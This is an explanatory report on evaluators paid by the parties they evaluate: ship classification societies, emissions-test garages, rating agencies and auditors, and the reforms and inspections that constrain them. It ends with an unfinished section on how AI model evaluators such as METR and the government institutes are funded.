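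Some flag states are poor supervisors because they earn fees from registering ships and owners can move their ships to another flag. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors in European and Canadian ports detained Cameroon-flagged ships in 44 of 138 inspections and Norwegian-flagged ships in 23 of 1,742. A classification society that surveys ships for a lax flag state may have no supervisor who wants strict surveys.

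Losing class can put a ship out of business. Hull insurance usually ends automatically, and the owner's liability insurer may refuse claims. The bank that financed the ship has typically made class a condition of the loan, and few reputable companies will hire an unclassed ship. Without valid safety certificates, a ship can't legally trade. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*, many shipping companies make no repairs until the threat of losing class forces them to.

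That threat is weak if another society will accept the ship. AVF counted more than 50 societies in 2023, but only 11 belonged to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members class most of the world's merchant tonnage.

### Changing society

Class-hopping means moving a ship to another classification society to escape the current one's demands. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for it in six years of port inspection records covering 7,500 ships. They jointly estimated the chances of changing flag and of changing society, since one event, such as a sale, can cause both. Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change flag and society.

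Cariou and Wolff's result shows that badly kept ships change societies more often. This is consistent with owners avoiding repairs, but other explanations also fit. Older ships tend to be in worse condition and may also be sold more often, and a buyer may prefer a society it already uses. An owner who wants to avoid replacing steel has a reason to move to a weaker society, but port authorities consider a ship's society when they decide which ships to inspect, so an owner who wants fewer inspections has a reason to move to one with a better record. Showing that badly kept ships move towards leniency would require following each ship to its new society and checking whether the old society's demands disappeared.

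TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reported on the Transatlantic, a small cargo ship built in 1997, as an example of "class jumping", or changing society in the hope of more lenient treatment. But a change can also expose old mistakes, even when the client chose the new evaluator, because that evaluator has no earlier verdict of its own to defend. ITIC, a marine insurer, describes a ship that changed society at the end of 2015. Four years later, the new society found that some of the ship's original glass lacked the required safety rating. The old society had classed the ship since it was built but never noticed the problem, and it contributed to the cost of new glass.

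### Detentions in European ports

Under port state control, any country can inspect foreign ships in its ports and hold a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. The inspectors work for the port's government, whose own coast is at risk, and the shipowner can't replace them. They check the work of classification societies roughly as the engineering colleges checked the auditors' work in Gujarat, though they usually board months after the society's last survey.

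Most European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025, a detention rate of 4.18%. Many of these detentions had nothing to do with the society that surveyed the ship. For example, a crew can wedge open a fire door the day after a survey finds no faults. For each fault serious enough to detain a ship, the inspector therefore decides whether the society was responsible. Inspectors held a society responsible in roughly one detention in seven.

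The Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) gives three-year totals for each society. These are some of them, with the rates worked out:

| Society | Inspections | Detentions counted against it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% |
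| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

Shipowners pay every society in the table, yet the highest detention rate is about 70 times the lowest. The figures for small societies are imprecise. Hellas Naval Bureau had six detentions in 106 inspections, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, but even 3% is far above the rate of any large society. The top of the ranking is fairly stable. ABS and DNV also held the first two places in the previous list from the Paris MoU (2025).

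Some of the gap between societies comes from differences in the ships they certify. Careful owners may prefer a strict society, and owners of old ships may find that only a lenient one will accept them. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which covers inspections in Europe and Asia from 2010 to 2021, finds that a ship's classification society and flag are both related to detention. But a society is still partly responsible for what inspectors find, because it can refuse to certify bad ships until they are repaired.

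Differences between inspectors also affect the figures. Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *La détention des navires par les Etats du Port*, studied 42,071 inspections in 14 countries around the Indian Ocean. A ship's chance of detention depended on its society, type and age, but also on the country that inspected it, even after allowing for differences between the ships. Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2017), in *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, found that results in the EU also varied with the country and the inspection team. Inspectors who know that a society has a bad record may also search its ships harder. This could exaggerate the differences between societies, though it seems unlikely to produce a seventyfold difference.

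The low rates at the top of the table don't mean that 99.9% of certificates are right, because port inspectors usually spend only a few hours on board and look at what they can easily reach, such as lifeboats, fire doors and documents. They seldom climb into ballast tanks to measure steel. A society that is strict about what they check could therefore have a low rate even if it is careless about the inside of the hull.

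The official categories are also very lenient. The Paris MoU sorts societies into high, medium and low performers by comparing them with a detention rate of 2%, but the average rate in 2025 was 0.43%. ABS had five detentions and would still have ranked as a high performer with more than 100. A large society whose standards fell considerably would therefore keep its category. The annual report warns of a "measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognised organisations, meaning societies in their public role) that hasn't yet affected the rankings.

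The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out a stricter system that starts in July 2027. A society will need a below-average detention rate to count as a high performer, and one with twice the average rate will count as a low performer. On the 2023–2025 figures, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai would fall from high to medium and Phoenix from medium to low, though the actual results will differ because the way faults are counted will also change. Instead of judging whether a society was to blame, inspectors will link each serious fault to a certificate, and the fault will count against whichever society issued or endorsed it. This leaves less room for inspectors to disagree, but some faults that appeared after an honest survey will also count against societies.

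### The Erika and the Prestige

On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a tanker built in 1975, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had classed it since 1998. *Liability Risk and Insurance* noted that four societies had classed the ship at different times, and took this as evidence that switching societies was too easy.

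The ship had corroded badly inside. When a yard in Montenegro repaired it in 1998, the owner's representative and the manager kept the steelwork to a minimum to save money, and RINA accepted the result. Less than a month before the sinking, a RINA surveyor in Sicily saw more corrosion but left closer measurements for a later visit, and the ship kept its class. He had seen signs of the problem and given the owner time, as surveyors routinely do.

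In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the owner's representative, the manager and the oil company Total, which had hired the ship. The court found that RINA had renewed the certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. It fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the four defendants to pay €192 million in damages between them. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

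The Prestige was a 26-year-old tanker carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its side opened in a storm off north-west Spain in November 2002. Spain refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke up six days later and polluted the Spanish and French coasts. ABS had supervised its special survey in China in 2001 and surveyed it again in Dubai about six months before it sank.

Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion, arguing that the society had recklessly classed a ship too weak to be at sea. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for ABS. It did not decide whether a society owes any duty to a country whose coast a classed ship pollutes, but held that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness to go to trial. The following year, when the wreck had been more than three kilometres underwater for over ten years, a court in Galicia trying the captain and others concluded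 that nobody had established exactly why the hull first failed.

The law has often protected classification societies from claims by people who didn't hire them. In 1986 a cargo ship called the Nicholas H developed cracks in its hull while crossing the Atlantic. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first called for permanent repairs, but agreed to temporary welding after the owner objected to the cost. The ship sank within days with a cargo worth about $6 million. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. In terms of the leniency condition, the surveyor's decision pleased the client, and the ruling limited what the society stood to lose if its leniency was exposed.

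Societies have also claimed the immunity of the states they act for. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out that defence in a case against RINA over an Egyptian ferry that sank with more than 1,000 people. It held that a society which inspects ships under a commercial contract doesn't normally exercise the powers of a state, even when it issues certificates on a state's behalf. Since then, victims have found it easier to sue a society in a European court, though they still have to prove fault.

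Investigators can learn a lot about one decision from a wreck, because they can obtain the survey reports and question the surveyor, but a wreck is poor evidence about a classification society as a whole. Suppose a strict society and a lenient one each class 2,000 ships, and the strict one loses an average of one ship a year and the lenient one two. In any given year, the strict society has a 63% chance of losing at least one ship, and the lenient society has an 86% chance. Someone who initially thought a society was equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance of leniency at only 58% after a year with at least one wreck. ABS, which classed the Prestige, now has the best record in the Paris MoU's table.

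Wreck investigators also look only at ships that sank, not at equally corroded ships that missed the storm or that another surveyor kept in dock. The Erika case is good evidence that a classification society can let a client put off work that can't safely wait, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Which checks keep societies strict

Port inspections are probably the strongest check on ship classification societies, at least for faults an inspector can see. They produce thousands of results a year that neither the shipowner nor the society controls, and anyone can look them up. They also give owners a reason to want a strict society, because a ship classed by a well-ranked society can expect fewer inspections and delays. Bond issuers in the 2000s had no such reason to want a strict rating agency. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) describes an additional "name and shame" list of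 societies that the Paris MoU introduced that year.

There is some evidence that the inspections improve ships. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 cases where inspectors saw the same ship again, they reported 63% fewer faults the second time. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to have a more ordinary one next time. The study measures the condition of ships, so it doesn't show whether the societies became stricter.

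For hidden steel, the rules on changing society matter more. When a ship moves from one IACS member to another, the old society must hand over its survey records, including any repairs it has demanded. The new one can't give the ship full class until the owner has dealt with anything overdue. This removes much of the benefit of switching societies to avoid repairs, and it gives members a reason to police each other, since a strict member loses business to a lenient one. But an owner can still leave the association altogether. Dozens of societies outside it may accept the ship, though the owner will often face higher insurance premiums and more attention from port inspectors.

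The European Union adds a legal penalty. Under a 2009 regulation, member states may delegate their inspections only to societies that the EU recognises. The European Commission assesses each society at least every two years, and can fine it up to 5% of its average annual turnover from this work or withdraw recognition. Losing recognition could put a small society out of business, but the threat is less believable for one of the largest, because thousands of ships would suddenly need someone else to certify them. Fines avoid that problem, and the Commission can impose them for bad work before a ship sinks.

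Insurers also send their own surveyors, mainly to older ships and to ships joining from another insurer. Most shipowners buy liability cover from mutual clubs, whose members share the cost of each other's accidents and so have good reason to keep unsafe ships out. But clubs compete for members, and one that demands expensive repairs may lose the owner to another club. Insurers who paid for AI evaluations would face the same problem. Clubs also survey only some ships, and in most cases they still rely on the classification society for the detailed work.

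Having money at stake doesn't guarantee a careful inspection either. Total ran its own checks on the tankers it hired, and it had accepted the Erika. The French courts held Total criminally responsible partly because of how it had vetted the ship.

These checks work best on owners who want to trade openly. The Paris MoU's annual report warns of substandard ships that pass along members' coasts without entering their ports, and of false flags and fraudulent certificates. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* reports that 36% of the ships sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag since being sanctioned, and that the average time before the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. An owner who has lost access to ordinary insurers, customers and ports has little to gain from a respected classification society's certificate.

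### Emissions tests in New York

A shipowner can use a strict classification society's certificate to get cheaper insurance and better customers, whereas a motorist gets nothing extra for passing a strict emissions test. Most American states that require these tests leave them to private garages, and the driver chooses the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied how competition between garages affected test results in New York State, using data on all 28 million computer-based tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages and other test stations.

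New York State fixed the price of an inspection at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less. Most also did repairs, which could bring in over $2,000 a year from a single car. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and more likely to leave if other stations were nearby. Failing a car brought in some repair work, but the owner could have the car retested elsewhere.

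Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each station. Stations had an average of 1.6 such competitors. The study compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same broad area. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each one turned roughly one fail in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times as much effect as the average one, and pass rates kept rising until there were about five or six competitors.

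Stations may cluster in places where people look after their cars better, so Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain competition caused the difference. But they found the effect mainly where a station had something to gain from leniency and an easy way to provide it:

| Tests | Effect of one more competitor on the pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.089 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.254 |
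| Cars from 2001 or later | about zero |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.073 |
| New stations | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | no clear effect |

Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, so stations had less need to please them. New stations had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory price. About three quarters of them closed within two years. Stations that served only their own fleets, such as those run by police departments and utilities, had no customers to lose and didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

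The average station tested about 600 cars a year, so it hardly depended on any single driver. Having many clients didn't keep it honest in the way Linda DeAngelo described for auditors, because nearly all of them wanted a pass, and a lenient station could expect its reputation to attract more.

The risk of punishment was modest. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover. Based on these and customer complaints, it revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109.

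Competition between nearby stations accounts for only a small part of the cars that pass when they should fail. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more of the 28 million tests would have been fails if no station had a competitor within 0.2 miles. They cite earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, which found that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The estimate leaves out any leniency caused by more distant competitors, though customers can easily drive a mile to another station. The harm may also be larger than the number of cars suggests, because the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions.

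The difference between older and newer cars came from a rule about the checks a car's computer runs on the emissions equipment. The computer stores a code if it finds a fault. A mechanic can erase the code, but this also resets the checks, and the car has to be driven for a while before they finish. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks unfinished, while newer cars could have only one. The extra unfinished check made it easier to erase a code and pass the car before the computer found the fault again. Older cars also differ in other ways, including how badly their owners need a lenient test. But pass rates otherwise rose with each newer model year and dropped sharply at 2001, the first model year under the stricter limit. For those newer cars, stations with more competitors were no more lenient than other stations.

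## What reforms of rating agencies and financial auditors achieved

After two financial scandals, Congress passed new rules for auditors and rating agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the mortgage crisis. Most of the new rules applied to every agency or auditor at once, so researchers had few unaffected firms for comparison. The best studies compare firms that a rule affected strongly with firms that it affected less.

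### A board to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to stop banks from choosing the agency that gave a mortgage security its first rating. Under Senator Al Franken's plan, a bank would apply to a new board on which investors held most of the seats. The board would pick a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or in rotation, without considering the bank's preference. Each year it would compare the agencies' ratings with how the securities had performed, and it could send more work to the accurate agencies. The bank would still pay the agency's fee. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the plan's full text.

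The final law contained only a weaker version, section 939F, which ordered the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (text from FindLaw). This wording left the SEC free not to set one up.

*Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, listed seven proposals for paying agencies differently, none of them in use. Of the people who wrote to the SEC, slightly more opposed all of these models than supported the board. Opponents feared that the models would be expensive and would replace old conflicts of interest with new ones. The SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012 and recommended a roundtable, which it held in May 2013, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. A few years later, Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* criticized the SEC for taking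 no further action.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) reports that the SEC staff's main doubt about assigned ratings was that banks might keep shopping for better ones. A bank that disliked its assigned rating could still buy others from agencies of its choice. The Senate's plan allowed this, but it also required any public statement about a rating to specify whether the board had assigned the agency, so a careful investor could have given the assigned rating more weight.

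The board would also have had trouble judging how accurate ratings were, because a mortgage security may take years to fail. Three agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on these products. A lottery would therefore have sent most of the work to the same firms at first, and they might have been no more careful than before.

### Unpaid ratings from rivals

The SEC had already adopted a milder remedy. In December 2009 it amended Rule 17g-5 so that rating agencies a bank hadn't hired could see the information the bank gave to the agency it did hire (Ulum and Van Gorp, 2010). Those rivals could then publish unsolicited, unpaid ratings. A bank that shopped for a lenient agency would risk being publicly contradicted by one it had rejected.

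Brian Grow of the rating agency Morningstar told National Mortgage News that full unsolicited ratings based on this information were scarce (*Unsolicited Ratings Encouraged More in Theory than in Practice*). Under the rule, an agency that had looked at nine deals had to rate the tenth and monitor it for the life of the deal, all without pay. Some of the information was confidential, so the agency couldn't cite it. The agency also saw only what the hired agencies had requested.

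The SEC meant the one-in-ten quota to stop agencies from browsing confidential files. An industry source told Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict* that the quota discouraged agencies from looking at deals at all. Kevin Duignan of Fitch was more positive in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, saying that the agencies now all had the same information. But that doesn't give an agency a commercial reason to publish an unpaid rating.

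Some agencies criticised deals they hadn't been hired to rate. Fitch said it would rate certain securities backed by rented houses no higher than A, while some hired agencies rated the top tranches AAA. Fitch gave a reason that others could check, so readers who suspected it of resenting the lost business could still judge the criticism for themselves. In three recent deals, the houses' yearly cash flow was less than 5% of the debt, compared with roughly 9% in typical deals backed by apartment buildings.

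### Liability and excessive caution

Rating agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that their ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. Dodd-Frank made them easier to sue by requiring an investor to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of a security. It also gave the SEC wider powers to punish agencies.

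Another provision made agencies liable as experts, like accountants, for ratings quoted in the official documents for a new security. The three largest agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Issuers of asset-backed securities had to include ratings, so the market for new asset-backed securities froze. The SEC suspended the requirement for these securities, and the suspension was still in force in 2024. The agencies therefore avoided the new liability for the products they had rated least accurately.

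Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested how the remaining changes affected corporate bond ratings. They compared 26,625 rating announcements, made between January 2006 and May 2012, from before and after Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010. For companies with similar finances, the odds of a junk rating rose by 19% after the law passed. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, rose by 84%, which raised the probability by about 14 percentage points for an average bond. Ratings should have become more accurate if the threat of lawsuits had made agencies more careful.

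Investors also seem to have taken downgrades less seriously. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the law and 0.65% after it. The response to upgrades didn't change.

Rating agencies predictably become too cautious when they risk being sued if a bond they rated well defaults, but not if a bond they rated poorly is repaid in full. Suppose a lawsuit over a default would cost an agency 100 times as much as the business it would lose by giving the bond a poor rating. The agency then does better by giving the poor rating whenever it thinks the chance of default is above 1%.

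The study's evidence for this is mixed. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, and the increase appears only after adjusting for companies' improving finances as the economy recovered. If the adjustment misses part of the recession's effect, the estimate will be wrong. The measure is also harsh. It counts a junk rating as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year, but most junk bonds don't, and an agency that rates a bond junk isn't predicting that it will. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the law, so there were no missed defaults of that kind for the law to prevent.

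Because the law covered the whole industry, Dimitrov and colleagues compared sectors. Where Fitch had a small market share, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with 35% elsewhere. The researchers infer that Moody's and S&P had a more valuable reputation to protect where Fitch's share was small, but this interpretation relies on Becker and Milbourn's disputed finding about Fitch. They also warn that their results may not apply to mortgage securities and similar products, where most of the rating inflation had occurred. The threat of liability might do more good for those products, but the study can't show whether it does.

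This caution may have harmed some companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the law than similar companies with no rating.

### Making a good rating worth less

Dodd-Frank also ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, and most had reportedly done so by 2024. This left agencies with less legal benefit to sell along with their opinions. *The Game Changer*, a study of new corporate bonds, found that companies near the line between junk and investment grade became less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about which side of the line a company was on, the third rating's effect on the company's borrowing costs also fell sharply.

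Companies seem to have been buying some of those ratings for their regulatory value. This suggests that regulators can reduce demand for favourable opinions without regulating the evaluator directly, though it doesn't show that the remaining ratings became more accurate. But regulators find it hard to avoid relying on ratings in an emergency. In early 2020 the Federal Reserve limited some of its pandemic lending programmes to companies with investment-grade ratings from major agencies.

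### Arthur Andersen and the value of a reputation

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. That was less than 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. If an honest report had a 50% chance of losing Enron as a client, the leniency condition implies that honesty was more profitable if the chance of exposure was above 0.3%. Andersen approved the accounts anyway. When Carl Bass, one of its in-house accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

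Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did. Jere Francis, in *What do we know about audit quality?* (2004), reports that Enron provided more than 35% of the office's revenue from listed companies. With that share and the same 50% chance of losing the client, the office would expect to earn more by being honest only if the chance of exposure was above about 18%. A limit on the share of a firm's fees that comes from one client would not have detected the office's dependence.

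Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in January Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found in *Shredded Reputation* (2002) that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, especially those audited by its Houston office. Investors seemed to trust those companies' accounts less. But Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree later argued that other news explained the falls, partly because Andersen audited many energy companies.

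Clients were slower to react. In *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (2005), Jan Barton found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in his sample stayed until prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. This may understate their concern, since only three and a half months had passed and companies usually appoint an auditor once a year. Companies that depended more on investors' attention left earlier. But the indictment, which threatened Andersen's right to audit listed companies, drove away far more clients than the scandal did. Andersen had also suffered little harm when the SEC fined it $7 million in June 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and had remained one of the big five.

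A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but the firm had already stopped auditing. Its collapse left four large audit firms, which made it harder for prosecutors to threaten another with collapse. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the firm if it paid $456 million and accepted outside supervision.

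### Whether companies get the opinion they want

An auditor can warn in its report that a company's accounts are unreliable or that the company may not survive. Companies that receive such a warning are more likely to change auditors, but most get another warning from the new auditor. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that switching auditors to get a better opinion seldom worked.

Clive Lennox pointed out the flaw in that comparison in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000). Suppose a troubled company has an 80% chance of another warning if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. Most companies that switch will still get a warning, even though switching lowered their chance of one. Each company's report should instead be compared with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice.

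Lennox estimated what audit reports British listed companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He based the estimates on their finances, their previous reports and the opinions that similar companies received. He found that the opposite decisions would have led to more warnings. Companies therefore seem to have shopped successfully for favourable opinions, whether by switching or by keeping a lenient auditor. This result relies on a statistical model of hypothetical reports, so it is less secure than the back-checks in Gujarat. But a count of switches followed by clean reports would miss most of this kind of shopping.

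### The ban on selling other services

Sarbanes-Oxley barred auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and most internal audit work. It also moved the power to hire the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of outside directors. Auditors could still sell tax advice with that committee's approval.

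The ban changed what auditors sold, but there is less evidence that it made audits stricter. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies before the ban and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they had paid their auditors for computer systems or internal audit, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditors learned more about the business from the tax work.

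These studies compare companies that chose how much to buy, and a careful company may buy more tax advice. They also can't rule out a few disastrous cases like Enron. But on this evidence, the ban probably improved independence in appearance more than independence in fact. The act introduced several other changes at about the same time, so a general improvement after 2002 wouldn't show that the ban had worked.

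### Compulsory rotation

An evaluator that must leave after a fixed term has less future income to protect by pleasing the client, and almost none in its last year. Its successor may also notice something it missed, as a ship's new classification society did with the unsafe glass. But the successor has to learn the client's business first, and may miss things that an evaluator familiar with it would have caught.

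Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, usually after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than usual in their first year but charged 16% less. They made up for the discount with higher fees later. Accounts were of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than later. South Korea required rotation from 2006 to 2010. Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett (2014) found that audit fees and hours rose, while audit quality stayed the same or fell slightly.

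Andersen's collapse forced its clients to change auditors. Some followed their Andersen team to its new firm, while others switched to an unfamiliar team. Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Grein and Brian Rountree (2007) compared the two groups and found no clear improvement in the accounts of companies that switched teams. Companies chose which group to join, so this isn't a proper experiment, but the finding agrees with the results from Italy and Korea. Rotation also leaves the client free to choose a lenient successor.

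The European Union adopted rotation for both auditors and rating agencies. Since 2016 it has generally limited an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, or up to 20 if the company invites competing bids. Its 2013 rotation rule for rating agencies covers only re-securitisations, which are products made from other securitised debts, as many CDOs were. After four years of rating products based on one bank's assets, an agency must stop for up to four years. The smallest agencies are exempt. Banks sold few of these products after the crisis, and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019, so the rule has applied to almost no products.

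### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, the large American audit firms reviewed each other's work. None had ever failed, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit whose members the SEC appoints. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't cut the board's budget by objecting to an unfavorable report.

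Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB now inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some audits, often risky ones, and read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They don't redo the audit, so the check is only partial, but they can find poor auditing even when the audited company never gets into trouble.

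Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including a foreign firm, must accept inspection, but for years China and several European countries refused to let the inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed visits. Auditors in the countries that allowed visits gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections began, so lasting differences between the countries are unlikely to explain the result, although another reform in the countries that allowed visits could.

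In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied the content of the inspection reports. Large American companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm gave more failing opinions afterwards. DeFond and Lennox compared each audit firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all the firms in a given year.

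Auditors could have produced that result by becoming too cautious, as rating agencies may have done after Dodd-Frank. To check this, DeFond and Lennox looked at companies whose accounts were wrong at the time and found that auditors gave them more failing opinions too, so at least some of the added strictness was justified. Inspectors can also criticise an auditor for lacking evidence whether its opinion was favourable or not, so an auditor can't satisfy them just by failing more clients.

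Audit fees rose after inspectors found more faults, probably because audit firms did more work. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left tended to be weaker, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. Their exit therefore seems to have improved audits, though it left small companies with fewer firms to choose from.

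An auditor that knows which files inspectors will read can prepare only those. KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff then revised those files to improve them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

Inspectors also need political support to gain access to audit firms. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges unless China let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, and China agreed in 2022. At the first two firms they visited, inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined.

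The PCAOB's position has since become less secure. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final law. In August 2026 the board was planning to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It was still active in November, when it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Its new standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work is due to take effect on 15 December 2026.

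## How AI evaluators are paid and what has been observed

Most of what outsiders know about pressure on AI evaluators comes from company announcements, journalists and the evaluators' own accounts. No public body inspects the evaluators' files, as the PCAOB does with auditors' files, and nobody has repeated their tests on a random sample of models, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. The fullest accounts come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that estimated the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its experience mainly shows the effects of depending on them for access to models. Much less is known about the commercial firms, whose position is closer to a rating agency's.

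### Who pays the evaluators

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer can't cut their budgets by switching to another evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency. But the institutes generally test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked one report could refuse to share its next model.

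Clients pay the commercial firms. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells assessments of AI controls alongside its cybersecurity work. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Accountants are entering the market too. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC, which combines an accountant's examination of a client's security controls with quarterly technical tests of the client's AI agents. Most of these firms have many clients outside advanced AI, so by DeAngelo's argument they should have less reason than a small specialist to cater to any one developer.

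Non-profits rely mainly on donations and grants, though some also charge developers for their work. METR is among the strictest about money. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations that staff at the leading developers make or direct. The donors it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

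### Free tokens and donors with shares

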